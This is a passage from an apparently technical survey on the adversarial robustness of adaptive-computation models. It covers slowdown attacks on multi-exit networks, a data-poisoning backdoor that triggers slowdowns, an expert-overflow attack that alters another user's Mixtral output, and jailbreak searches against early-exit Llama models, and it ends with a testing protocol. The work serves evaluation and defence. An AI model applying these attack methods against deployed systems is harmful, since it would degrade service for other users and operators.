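- The number of outputs varies in object detectors. False detections create work for whatever comes next, such as software that tracks each object from frame to frame.

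The maximum amount of computation differs between these classes, and sometimes within one. A multi-exit network can't do more than run all its blocks and exits. A neural ODE with an adaptive solver has no inherent limit, because the solver can always take smaller steps. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on neural ODEs, AntiNODE, that raised latency by 335 percent.

Most of these attacks assume white-box access. Rathnasuriya and colleagues list the lack of demonstrations on large production systems as one of the gaps in the evidence.

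### Defences that restore one measure and not the other

Rathnasuriya and colleagues tested two simple filters, JPEG compression and spatial smoothing, which may remove a perturbation before the model sees the image. These are the results for a multi-exit ResNet-56 under DeepSloth:

| Images | Accuracy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.99% | 0.54 |
| Attacked | 19.85% | 0.01 |
| Attacked, then JPEG compression | 52.19% | 0.08 |
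| Attacked, then smoothing | 57.13% | 0.33 |

Smoothing regains about 60 percent of both the lost accuracy and the lost efficacy. Compression regains more than half of the lost accuracy but only about an eighth of the lost efficacy, so the two filters look about equally good if only accuracy is measured.

The opposite happened with image captions, where compression restored the normal amount of computation but not the quality of the captions. An attack lengthened the captions from 10.7 to 62 tokens and reduced their BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference captions, from 0.16 to 0. Compression brought the length back to 11 tokens but raised the BLEU score only to 0.077.

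Rathnasuriya and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect attacked inputs. Their accuracy ranged from 51 percent, hardly better than guessing, to 85.6 percent. Compressing the attacked images first reduced one detector's accuracy from 64.5 to 29.1 percent, so compression and detection may not combine well as defences.

Even the smoothing result is optimistic if, as seems likely, the attacker crafted the images without the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can include it, or a smooth approximation of it, when computing gradients.

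Hong and colleagues instead suggest flagging users whose inputs bypass the early exits more often than the calibration images did. This directly tracks what the attack changes, but it would also flag honest users with difficult images. For language classifiers, Gu and colleagues describe an audit called WAFFLE in which adversarial training failed and rewriting the input with a conversational model worked comparatively well. Such a rewrite could easily take more computation than the early exits save.

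### Does the attacker control the input?

DeepSloth requires an attacker to alter images before the model receives them, and Hong and colleagues give a compromised camera as an example. An attacker with that access could often do more direct harm, such as blocking the picture. Anyone can submit an input to a public service, but an attacker could also submit naturally difficult images or send more requests, neither of which requires computing a perturbation.

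The objection is strongest when the attack only wastes computation, and weaker when the victim loses something more valuable than the attacker's effort. For example, a late answer is useless to a car. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the attacker's effort alongside the slowdown, and note that very few papers do.

Some attackers can poison the training data instead of crafting each input. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks*, poisoned a small share of the data to plant a hidden trigger. The resulting networks slow down on any image that carries the trigger, while clean images need almost the same computation as before, so a speed test on clean data would not find the problem. Gu and colleagues also cite poisoning of multi-exit networks that prevents early exits without any trigger, although that should show up in an ordinary speed test.

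### What a hard cap can and cannot do

An engineer can limit the damage by capping the computation that any input may use. In a multi-exit network, the last exit already provides a cap. A system with enough capacity to run every input at full depth will still answer on time under a DeepSloth attack, but it will lose the energy savings of exiting early.

A tighter cap forces the model to answer from an early exit, which can turn a slowdown into a loss of accuracy. In the three-exit example, under a cap of 60 percent, the 85 pictures that would have reached the last exit would get their answers from exit 2. The attack has pushed exit 2 towards a uniform output, so these answers may be little better than guesses. A tester therefore has to measure accuracy under the slowdown attack with the cap on.

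*AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in larger systems, by attacking pipelines in which one model's output decides which other models run and how often. In a traffic-monitoring pipeline, a detected car triggers a step that takes 332 billion operations, while a detected person triggers one that takes 10.4 billion. Steering the attack towards cars multiplied the total computation by 1,254, compared with 41 for people. Five of the six pipelines used untrained weights, so factors of this size may not occur in working systems.

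The sixth pipeline was a more realistic version of the traffic monitor, with batching and limited buffers between models. When it dropped no data, the attack cut its throughput from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second. With a limit on the buffers, it kept its speed but lost 96.7 percent of the detections. Li and colleagues conclude that such defences redirect the attack without removing it.

The cap also has to limit the compute-intensive work itself. Gu and colleagues distinguish a cap on the work that enters a compute-intensive stage from a cap on the results that leave it. Their example is a test of object detectors in which the maximum number of reported objects was lowered from 300 to 10. The detector applied this limit only after the compute-intensive filtering step, so the limit did not reduce the work in that step, even though it seemed to neutralise four attacks. In a multi-exit network,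 the cap has to limit the number of blocks that run.

### How batching changes the cost

Hong and colleagues assume that the model processes one image at a time. Servers usually process images in batches, and in a simple implementation, the whole batch runs until its slowest image is finished. If 90 percent of clean images stop early and a batch has 16 images, the chance that all of them stop early is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 percent. Batching therefore removes most of the saving even without an attack, so an attacker can remove little more.

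In a smaller batch, a single attacked image can delay the others too. The chance that all the images in a batch of four stop early is about 66 percent, but one attacked image reduces it to zero. A server can avoid this by replacing each image as it finishes, so that each image again uses only its own share of the computation.

Batch size also matters for other kinds of adaptive computation. Rathnasuriya and colleagues report that an attack on activation sparsity, the share of values in a network that are zero and need no arithmetic, increased memory use by 12 percent for batches of 2 and by 1.8 percent for batches of 16. Gu and colleagues warn that extra operations may not cause a proportional delay, because moving data or starting each computation may take most of the time. An attack can therefore increase the number of operations by a different proportion than the running time on real hardware,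 and a slowdown measured one image at a time may not carry over to a busy server.

### Why accuracy and cost belong in one report

The results for the VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 show what each number misses:

| Images | Accuracy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89% | 0.77 |
| Average PGD | 10% | 0.85 |
| DeepSloth | 13% | 0.01 |
| DeepSloth, preserving accuracy | 81% | 0.02 |

A tester who measured only accuracy would rank the attack in the last row as the mildest of the three, and one who measured only efficacy would find that the model does better under average PGD than under no attack. Different attacks cause the lowest accuracy and the most computation, so a tester has to run one aimed at each and record both accuracy and efficacy every time.

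A developer can also change the thresholds to improve either robust accuracy or efficacy while worsening the other. If no input can pass an early threshold, every input runs to the last exit, so a slowdown attack can't make the model compute more, but the model saves no computation either. If every input passes at exit 1, the amount of computation never changes, and the model is only as accurate as that exit. Robust accuracy measured at one setting and efficacy measured at another would describe two different deployed models.

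For a system with a deadline, an image is safe only if no permitted perturbation makes the answer wrong or late. Suppose attacks on accuracy cause wrong answers on 40 of 100 images, and a slowdown attack makes the model miss the deadline on 35 of the other 60. Robust accuracy is 60 percent, but at most 25 images reliably get a correct answer in time.

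## Mixture-of-experts and language models with variable computation

Nearly all the results so far come from image classifiers, most of them small. Large language models also vary their computation, but usually by routing each token to selected experts, running the same layers several times, or writing a longer or shorter answer. Some faults of multi-exit classifiers recur in these models. In mixture-of-experts models, the path for one input can also depend on what other users have sent, which can cause a fault that multi-exit networks lack.

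### How a router chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer contains n experts and a router. For each token, the router takes the token's current representation z (a list of numbers) and gives every expert i a score g_i(z). The layer's output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs e_i(z):

$$\text{MoE}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(z)\,e_i(z).$$

In a sparse layer, only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the others get a weight of zero. Suppose there are four experts, k = 2, and the scores for one token are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Experts 1 and 2 run, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling. Mixtral-8×7B, an open language model, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion of them for each token.

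If a perturbation moves expert 3's score just past expert 2's, expert 3 replaces expert 2 and the output jumps. PGD can mishandle this jump for the same reason it mishandles a hard gate.

Many systems also limit how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch, so that no expert gets far more work than the rest. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual formula for this capacity:

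$$B_e=\text{round}\left(\frac{k\,C\,B\,T}{n}\right),$$

where B is the number of inputs in the batch, T the number of tokens in each, and C a slack factor. With C = 1, the experts have just enough room if the router spreads the tokens evenly. A token whose expert is full either goes to another expert or skips that expert's computation.

### When the experts change but the answer does not

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, asked whether the router makes a model easier to attack. Their theory concerns a smooth version of the layer, in which every expert runs. With two experts that output f_1 and f_2 with weights p and 1 − p, the router adds a term of size

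$$p(1-p)\,|f_1-f_2|\,\|s_1-s_2\|$$

to the gradient, where s_1 and s_2 are the router's own weights for the two experts. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the router is undecided and about 0.05 when p = 0.95. The router is therefore a weak point mainly where it is undecided and the experts disagree.

They also prove that experts can make a model more stable. If the experts are linear, the routing is fixed and each expert's data lie in a separate orthogonal subspace, the model's output can change more slowly with the input than a single linear model's, by a factor of up to √E for E experts (about 5.7 for 32 experts). The result depends heavily on these assumptions. In their counterexample, two experts receive mirror-image inputs with the same target values, and the single model is more stable, but only because it outputs zero for every input, which makes it useless.

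The experiments compared ViT-B/32, a dense image classifier (one that uses all its parameters for every input), with V-MoE-B/32, which replaces every second feedforward layer with 32 experts and uses two of them for each image patch. When attacked with 40 steps of PGD on ImageNet, the MoE model made fewer errors than the dense one over a wide range of perturbation limits. It also made fewer errors when both models were adversarially trained.

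The comparison is somewhat uneven. The MoE model needs 12.4 billion operations per image and the dense model 8.9 billion, although the paper's abstract describes them as using the same amount of computation. The MoE model also has a lower error on clean images, 17.8 percent against 19.3. The PGD attack was fairly weak because each step was one-fortieth of the perturbation limit, so a pixel could reach the limit only if all 40 steps went in the same direction. However, a 100-step attack with AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack, gave the same ranking.

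The attacks often changed which experts ran. To measure this, Puigcerver and colleagues counted all the experts that a patch used before or after the attack, and calculated the fraction that it used at only one of those times. A patch that swaps one of its two experts scores two-thirds. In one layer, the average reached about 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under AutoPGD. The second figure is what would result if three-quarters of the patches swapped one expert and the rest swapped none. They conclude that experts with nearly equal scores probably give similar outputs. Raising the loss that training uses to balance the load between experts gave the attacker no significant advantage.

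A change of path is therefore a poor sign of failure in V-MoE, whereas in a multi-exit network it can determine the answer. The warning about lagging gradients still applies to V-MoE, because Puigcerver and colleagues did not try an attack that accounts in advance for a change of experts.

### Testing routers and experts separately

An attack can fool an MoE model by sending the input to the wrong experts or by fooling the right ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the two. In their ResNet-18, each expert is half the channels of a layer, and a router picks one of two experts at every such layer. They gave only the routers adversarial training, attacked the whole model with PGD-50 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and recorded whether any choice of expert changed. The paper reports the top-left cell and the totals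 for the first row and first column, and the other figures follow from these (all in percent):

| | Same experts | Different experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 31.74 | 5.90 | 37.64 |
| Wrong answer | 44.53 | 17.83 | 62.36 |
| Total | 76.27 | 23.73 | 100 |

A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the experts changed would miss 71 percent of the wrong answers (44.53 out of 62.36). Errors were more common when the experts changed (75 percent, compared with 58 percent when they didn't), but this doesn't prove that the change caused them, because those images may have been easier to attack.

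When Chen and colleagues then gave the experts adversarial training as well, the whole model became more robust but the routers became less so. Their remedy is to alternate, updating the routers while the experts stay fixed and then the experts while the routers stay fixed, with fresh attacks each time. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent:

| Network and training | ResNet-18, PGD-50 | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, PGD-50 | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
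|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 50.13 | 44.72 | 51.75 | 45.13 |
| Dense, half the channels | 48.12 | 42.24 | 50.66 | 44.14 |
| MoE, ordinary adversarial training | 45.57 | 40.42 | 46.73 | 41.11 |
| MoE, alternating training | 51.83 | 45.13 | 55.73 | 45.89 |

With ordinary adversarial training, the MoE network is less robust than a dense network of half the width, the reverse of the V-MoE ranking. Architecture and training evidently matter more than the presence of a router. Alternating training makes the MoE more robust than the half-width network, but most of its lead over the full dense WideResNet depends on the choice of attack, since the lead shrinks from 4 points under PGD to 0.8 under AutoAttack.

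AutoAttack is stronger than PGD in every row, but it was not stronger on most of the multi-exit networks that Xu and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that these MoE networks have only one output, so a tester can't aim at the wrong exit. Having one output removes the attack-defence mismatch, but testers still need to use several kinds of attack.

### Answers that depend on the rest of the batch

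*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains that inputs in the same batch cannot affect one another in a language model without MoE layers. In an MoE model, they can if each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens. Suppose two users each send two tokens, the router ranks expert 1 highest for all four, and that expert has room for two. A router that fills places in batch order gives both to the first user, so the second user's tokens cannot use expert 1, even though that user's input has not changed.

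Hayes and colleagues used this to attack Mixtral. By default, Mixtral has no capacity limit and is not vulnerable, so they added one. Their batch had eight inputs of 12 tokens each, 96 in total, and each expert could accept 38 tokens. The target input was the sum 1 + 1, placed last in the batch. The attacker controlled the other seven inputs and could see the model's output scores.

Before the attack, the model gave "2" a probability of 25.9 percent and "1" about 20 percent. The attack left the target's text unchanged and searched randomly over the other seven inputs until they filled one expert and a token of the target lost its place there. "1" then became the most likely answer.

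The attack succeeded at C = 0.8 and C = 1.6 but failed at C = 2 and above. It also failed when the target came first in the batch. The same seven inputs changed the answer to a second sum but not to a third. The narrow margin between "2" and "1" also made the target's answer easy to change. Hayes and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say it is unclear whether deployed models face a practical risk.

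The attack failed when the batch order was random, when expert capacity had more slack, and when experts were sampled randomly. This is weak evidence for those defences, because the attack used a random search that Hayes and colleagues expect to be extremely inefficient. Random sampling also gives more chances to an attacker who can resubmit inputs, as random exits do.

A robustness test for such a model has to include the rest of the batch. Let F(x, S) be the deployed model's output for input x when the other inputs in the batch are S. Then x is safe only if F(x + δ, S) is correct for every permitted perturbation δ and every S that an attacker could arrange. Testing one input at a time leaves S empty, so it cannot reveal failures caused by the other inputs.

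It may also test a different model, because each expert's capacity depends on the batch size. With the settings above and C = 1.6, a batch of one gives each expert room for round(2 × 1.6 × 12 / 8) = 5 tokens. In another experiment by Hayes and colleagues, six of the target prompt's 12 tokens went to the same expert, so the prompt would overflow that expert even when alone in the batch, without any attacker.

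Even without a capacity limit, one user's input could influence another's experts, because some newer methods for speeding up MoE models choose experts for a batch as a whole. *XShare* (2026) does this because tokens in a batch of 32 together use 62 percent of all experts, and tokens in a batch of 64 use 95 percent, so the hardware has to load almost all of them. *Lynx* (2024) also takes the whole batch into account when selecting experts.

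Rounding errors can have a similar effect without an attacker. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) sent the same prompt to several models in different batches. The models always took the most probable next token, so the text should have stayed the same. Over five repeats, the dense Qwen3-8B produced one version of the text and the dense Qwen3-14B produced two. Among MoE models, Qwen3-30B-A3B produced two versions and gpt-oss-20b produced an average of 3.8.

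A first run showed a larger gap between the dense and MoE Qwen models, but that gap did not recur. The models differ in size and design, and Verma did not record which experts ran, so the results don't show that routing caused the variation. The text can also change without changing the answer.

Serving software can affect robustness scores too. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which a change of software alone moved the success rate of jailbreaks by 8.9 points on identical weights. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse.)

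Scoring the deployed model matters even more here, because that model now includes the batch and the serving software. Full access to the weights is enough to predict the path under a threshold rule, but here the attacker also has to know or control the batch.

### Early exits in language models

The SAME attack can eliminate most of the computation that text classifiers save by using exits. For models that generate text, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) say in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* that the effect of variable depth on jailbreaks was unexplored before their work. They added exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 of two 32-layer Llama models without changing the original weights. They ran a gradient-based prompt search against each exit and against the full model, using 50 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks.

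Both models were most vulnerable at full depth. In the Llama 3 model, the attack success rate on both benchmarks was 28 percent at full depth and 2 to 4 percent at the earliest exit. In the Llama 2 model, it fell only from 44 to 36 percent on one benchmark and from 54 to 46 percent on the other. Each of those drops is four requests out of 50, which is weak evidence that Llama 2's early exits are safer.

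An early exit may also resist an attack because it is too weak to give a useful answer. Llama 3's earliest exit scored 31 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25 percent. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the next exit scored 61 percent, almost the same as the full model, and attacks on it still succeeded far less often. But that exit did much worse than the full model on other tests.

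The search could also have worked less well there. In Llama 3, its final loss was three times as high at the earliest exit as at full depth. A longer or better search might close part of the gap.

Najmuldeen and Mousavi aimed each attack at the exit that gave the answer, which avoids the mismatch found in image classifiers. But they fixed the exit in advance, used one kind of attack, and left exit policies to future work. Their experiment therefore doesn't test models that pick an exit for each token by confidence or models that skip middle layers.

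If each token could exit at a different depth, choosing a target would be much harder. With four possible depths and an answer of 20 tokens, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible paths, too many to list in a payoff matrix like AIMER's.

Some exit rules also change while the model is in use. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) argues that fixed thresholds work poorly when the data change. Its method keeps adjusting the threshold by trying several and favouring those that have earned the highest reward. The reward combines confidence with an estimate of how reliable that confidence is, and subtracts a penalty for late exits.

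The exit rule was designed for natural changes in the data, not for an attacker. Under such a rule, earlier inputs help determine where the next one exits, so a tester who resets the model before each input could miss failures that build up over a sequence. As with image classifiers, each exit needs testing, but a single list of exit frequencies does not describe a model with such a rule.

### Language models that repeat layers

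A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) gives its effective depth as L × R, where L is the number of layers in the block and R is the number of loops. An operator can raise R without retraining the model. If the model can answer after any loop, each loop count acts much like an exit in an early-exit network.

*Right Direction, Wrong Step* (2026) examines how extra loops can undo progress on a task, which resembles destructive overthinking. The highest loop count is therefore not necessarily the best for clean inputs.

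*Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) has the design closest to a cross-exit test. It covers two sizes of the looped model Ouro and three automated attack methods. The researchers built 48 sets of adversarial prompts, each against a model running one, two, three or four loops, then tested every set at all four loop counts. This can separate prompts that work at only one depth from those that carry over to others, which a test at the default depth cannot do.

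Other studies add random noise to the model's internal state. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) adds it to the initial input and between loops. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) adds it to the loop's starting state and finds that the number of loops does not predict robustness. The paper attributes the model's robustness partly to training from random starting states and partly to the prompt, which is fed in again without noise at every loop.

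An attacker who changes the prompt gets the same advantage, because the model receives the altered prompt again at every loop. Resistance to random noise in the state is therefore weak evidence of resistance to adversarial prompts. Testing every depth that users can encounter makes as much sense here as it does for exits. However, stopping deeper does not use different layers here, because every loop uses the same weights.

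### Reasoning models and the length of the answer

A reasoning model varies its computation mainly by writing more or fewer tokens before it answers. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) distinguishes adding computation along the sequence in this way from repeating layers, which adds it within the model's depth. A fixed-depth model applies the same layers to every token but can still use ten times as much computation on one question as on another.

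Verma measured how accuracy depends on the number of tokens allowed. The test used Qwen3-8B, without its separate thinking mode, on 1,319 school mathematics problems, and only the limit changed:

| Token limit | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Doubling the limit from 256 to 512 adds about 40 points, but doubling it again adds only one. In a separate run with thinking mode on and a limit of 256, the reasoning used up the entire limit, and accuracy was 8.4 percent. Verma warns against comparing this run directly to the one without thinking, because thinking leaves less room for the answer under the same limit.

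These figures measure accuracy and computation on ordinary problems with no attacker, so they do not measure robustness. However, they suggest how a slowdown attack that lengthens the output could also reduce accuracy. If an attack evenly stretched every solution to twice its length, a 512-token limit would cut off the same 59 percent of answers that a 256-token limit cuts off now. Accuracy would fall from 92 to about 52 percent, even if every reasoning step stayed correct.

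A multi-exit network can return class probabilities at any exit, though stopping early may give a worse answer. A reasoning model stopped at a token limit may not have produced an answer at all. The operator's token limit also bounds the model's computation, which could otherwise continue until the model produces an end marker, whereas a multi-exit network always stops by its last exit. As with exit thresholds, evaluations have to measure robust accuracy and computation under the same limit.

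## How to test an adaptive model, step by step

An attack on an adaptive-computation model can fail because it targets the wrong exit, doesn't account for the exit rule or follows a misleading gradient. The protocol below guards against all three. It is for multi-exit classifiers, because most of the evidence is about them. Some steps rest on published results, and others are inferences that nobody has tested as a procedure.

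| Step | What the tester does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freeze the weights, thresholds, batching and randomness | Published cases in which thresholds, batches or random draws changed the answer |
| 2 | State what the attacker knows and how many tries they get | Published results on repeated tries; otherwise inference |
| 3 | Run several kinds of attack | Published results for most kinds; the path-aware loss and the use of neighbouring groups are untested |
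| 4 | Score every altered input on the deployed model | Follows from the definition of robust accuracy |
| 5 | Count an input as robust only if it survives every attack | AutoAttack's own rule, extended to exits by inference |
| 6 | Repeat at other thresholds | One published sweep, on a small network |
| 7 | Compare with static networks | Published comparisons; equal attack effort is an inference |
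| 8 | Report accuracy by exit, exit frequencies, computation and attack effort | Inference from failures that a single score has hidden |

### Fixing the model and the attacker

The tester has to record which quantity the thresholds apply to. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, computation stops at an exit when its highest raw score (before conversion to probabilities) passes the threshold. Their four-exit ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has thresholds of 6.33, 5.62 and 4.85 at the first three exits.

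This rule can pick a different exit than a rule based on probability would. With three classes, scores of 7, 6.8 and 1 pass the 6.33 threshold, although the top class has a probability of only 0.55. Scores of 5, −2 and −2 don't pass, although the top class has a probability of 0.998. DeepSloth pushes every early exit towards equal probabilities, but ten equal scores of 8 would still pass the threshold. A slowdown attack on this model therefore has to lower the highest score.

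Some exit rules also depend on the device. The *UniExit* controller of Guan and colleagues reuses cached predictions of running time and becomes more conservative after an abrupt change in the hardware's state, so its choice of exit can depend on what the device was doing before the picture arrived. A tester can fix the time budget, clock frequencies and background load, clear the cache before each picture, and repeat the test under other loads. If an attacker can load the device as well as alter the picture, a picture is safe only if the answer is right at every exit the load could force.

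For models whose answers depend on the batch, the tester also fixes the batch size and order and says who controls the other inputs.

Step 2 matters most for random models. Xu and colleagues' game covers only an attacker with one try and no feedback. The tester needs a different score for an attacker who can resubmit a picture or learns the draw in advance. If the model exits by a plain threshold rule, the tester has no reason to hide the exit from an attacker with full access.

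### Which attacks to run

For each input, the tester runs:

- a gradient attack such as PGD-100 on every group of neighbouring exits, which includes each exit alone and all the exits together
- a path-aware attack for each exit i, using the loss J_i, which includes the exit rule
- a black-box attack, such as Square Attack, that uses only the deployed model's output
- a slowdown attack, such as DeepSloth

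A network with L exits has L(L + 1)/2 groups of neighbouring exits. The table compares attacking all of these groups with attacking every possible set of exits. The times are for PGD-20 on 10,000 images at 3.9 milliseconds per image, the speed Xu and colleagues measured on their four-exit ResNet-18. Larger networks would probably be slower.

| Exits | All sets | Time | Neighbouring groups | Time |
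|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 10 minutes | 10 | 6 minutes |
| 7 | 127 | 1.4 hours | 28 | 18 minutes |
| 14 | 16,383 | 7 days | 105 | 1.1 hours |
| 27 | 134,217,727 | 165 years | 378 | 4 hours |

AIMER avoids most of this work by estimating the best set on a small sample, but then uses that set for every image. Using neighbouring groups takes little enough compute that the tester can run every attack on every image, as step 5 requires.

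With four exits, attacking only neighbouring groups leaves out five sets, such as exits 1 and 3. Xu and colleagues plot only neighbouring groups when they show the mismatch between the exits attacked and the exit that answers, but they don't test whether those groups are enough. Omitting the other sets probably matters little for a threshold model, because a single exit gives the answer and an attacker never has to fool two distant exits at once. A tester can check by attacking some of the omitted sets on a few hundred images and counting the new failures.

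*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack similar to the path-aware attack. It targets cascades, chains of separate networks in which the first network that can certify its own answer supplies the output. The attack, CasA, goes through the networks that disagree with the cascade's current answer. For each one, it uses PGD to search for a perturbed input on which that network certifies its answer and no earlier network does. It treats the last network separately, because that network answers even without a certificate. With thresholds in place of certificates, CasA's search is nearly the same as the one for exits. CasA found failures on up to 88 percent of the inputs that a cascade had classified correctly and certified as robust.

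Results on Tiny ImageNet suggest that the choice of exits can matter more than the search method. Xu and colleagues attacked a five-exit MSDNet with PGD-100 and with VMI-FGSM, an attack designed to transfer well between networks. With the max-average recipe, accuracy was 17.17 percent under PGD-100 and 13.27 percent under VMI-FGSM. Using AIMER to choose the exits lowered accuracy to 10.10 and 10.21 percent, respectively.

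### Scoring each input by its worst result

The tester runs every altered picture through the deployed model, whatever the attack was meant to do, because the attack's measure of success can be wrong, as it was for the dummy-class defence that Yu and colleagues broke. A picture made by a slowdown attack also counts against accuracy if the model's answer is wrong.

Suppose a tester attacks two exits of a deterministic model and scores 100 pictures:

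| Pictures | Attack on exit 1 | Attack on exit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | wrong answer | right answer |
| 15 | right answer | wrong answer |
| 25 | wrong answer | wrong answer |
| 40 | right answer | right answer |

Of 100 pictures, the attack on exit 1 breaks 45 and the attack on exit 2 breaks 40, which gives robust accuracies of 55 and 60 percent. Together, the two attacks break 60 different pictures, so the true robust accuracy is at most 40 percent. It could be lower, because a better search might break some of the remaining 40. A tester who reported only the lower of the two separate results, 55 percent, would overstate the model's robustness.

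With x_j^a for picture j after attack a, the score to report is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \min_a\ \mathbf{1}\big[F(x_j^{a})\text{ gives the class } y_j\big].$$

The unaltered picture counts as one of the attacks, so ordinary mistakes count too. Published scores that use one target for the whole test set, or take the lowest of several averages, are always at least as high as this one.

### Models that draw an exit at random

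The same rule gives meaningless results on a random model. Suppose a model answers from exit 1 with probability 0.4 and from exit 2 with probability 0.6. For one picture, attack *a* fools only exit 1 and attack *b* fools only exit 2, so the model is right with probability 0.6 under *a* and 0.4 under *b*.

If the tester tries each altered picture once and requires both answers to be right, the picture passes with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Trying *a* again would lower that probability to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, even though the tester would learn nothing new about the model. If the model were deterministic, repeating a try would not change the result.

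For an attacker with one try and no knowledge of the draw, the right figure is 0.4, because that attacker would choose *b*. The tester averages over the draws first, then takes the worst attack:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \min_a\ \sum_D s(D)\,\mathbf{1}\big[f_D(x_j^{a})\text{ gives the class } y_j\big],$$

where s(D) is the probability of drawing the set of exits D, and f_D is the answer from that set. If the attacker knows the draw in advance, the order changes: the tester finds the worst attack for each draw and then averages. That gives zero in the example, since the attacker uses *a* against exit 1 and *b* against exit 2. An attacker who can submit *b* ten times, with a fresh draw each time, leaves the model right on all ten with a probability of about 0.0001.

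When the choice of exit is the only random part, the tester can run every exit once on each altered picture and add up the probabilities of the exits that classify it correctly. The sum is the exact probability that the model classifies that picture correctly. Other randomness, such as added noise, requires sampling. With 100 runs, an estimated probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, so the tester should pick the most damaging attack from one batch of runs and score it on a new batch.

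### Other thresholds and static baselines

In a threshold sweep, only the path-aware and black-box attacks have to run again at each setting. PGD on a group of exits and DeepSloth don't use the thresholds, so the tester can store every exit's output for each altered picture and work out the deployed answer at any setting with a few lines of code.

Changing a threshold can repair one failure and cause another. In this made-up example, a network has two exits, and both pictures show a cat:

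| Altered picture | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Answer at threshold 0.80 | Answer at threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog, 0.86 | cat, 0.95 | dog | cat |
| B | cat, 0.86 | dog, 0.95 | cat | dog |

The published evidence doesn't settle which effect is usually larger. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Efficiency and Safety*, used formal verification, which proves robustness mathematically, on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.005. As they raised the threshold, accuracy, running time and robustness all rose. The original network without exits, which they treat as a threshold of 1, was the most robust. But their measure of robustness leaves out pictures on which the verifier reached no verdict. Proofs took longer at higher thresholds, so the set of pictures with a verdict may have changed with the threshold.

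L2W-DEN showed the opposite result. Xu and colleagues found it 11 points more robust with the exit rule than when it always answered from its main exit, although the rule lowered its clean accuracy from 83.20 to 81.64 percent. Some of the difference in robustness may be measurement error, because AIMER can match a fixed exit exactly but can only approximate a threshold rule.

Switching off the exit rule in this way isolates the effect of the rule. To measure the effect of exits and rule together, the tester also needs an ordinary network with the same backbone and the same adversarial training. The WideResNet results of Xu and colleagues show why both baselines are useful:

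| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.31% | 43.78% |
| Multi-exit network, exit rule off | 86.82% | 49.37% |
| Multi-exit network, exit rule on | 86.85% | 49.23% |

Clean accuracy is nearly equal. The exit rule contributes none of the gain in robustness, so the gain must come from the multi-exit architecture or its training. The table doesn't report computation, so we can't use it to compare the model with a smaller network that uses the same amount.

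To compare the adaptive model with a static network at equal computation, the tester chooses a static network that uses as much computation as the adaptive model averages on clean inputs. An attack can change which exits the inputs take and make the computation unequal, so the tester also reports computation under attack.

Attack effort also has to match between the adaptive model and the static network. A 14-exit model faces 105 group attacks per picture, and each additional attack can lower its worst-case score but never raise it. If the static network faces only one attack, the comparison favours the static network. A reasonable correction is to run that attack on the static network with 105 random restarts.

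### A sample report

Exit frequencies can stay the same even when individual inputs change exits. If an attack sends ten pictures from exit 1 to exit 3 and ten others from exit 3 to exit 1, the totals don't change. Haque and Yang measure the shift for each picture by subtracting the original's exit number from the altered version's. On CIFAR-100, more than 45 percent of their FGSM pictures left more than one exit later than the originals. A full report would include this shift along with the frequencies.

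All the figures in the following report are invented.

- **Model:** three-exit ResNet for CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. Thresholds on the highest probability are 0.90 at exit 1 and 0.85 at exit 2. Stopping at exits 1, 2 and 3 takes 30, 60 and 100 percent of the full computation.
- **Setting:** 1,000 test images, one image per batch, no randomness.
- **Attacker:** full access to the weights and thresholds, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.
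- **Effort per image:** ten gradient searches of 100 steps each (six groups of exits, three path-aware searches and one slowdown attack), plus 5,000 queries for Square Attack. Each static network faces ten restarts of PGD-100 and the same number of queries.

| Attack | Accuracy | Stop at exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Mean computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 53% |
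| PGD, exit 1 | 58.0% | 64% | 21% | 15% | 47% |
| PGD, exit 2 | 55.2% | 48% | 33% | 19% | 53% |
| PGD, exit 3 | 53.9% | 45% | 28% | 27% | 57% |
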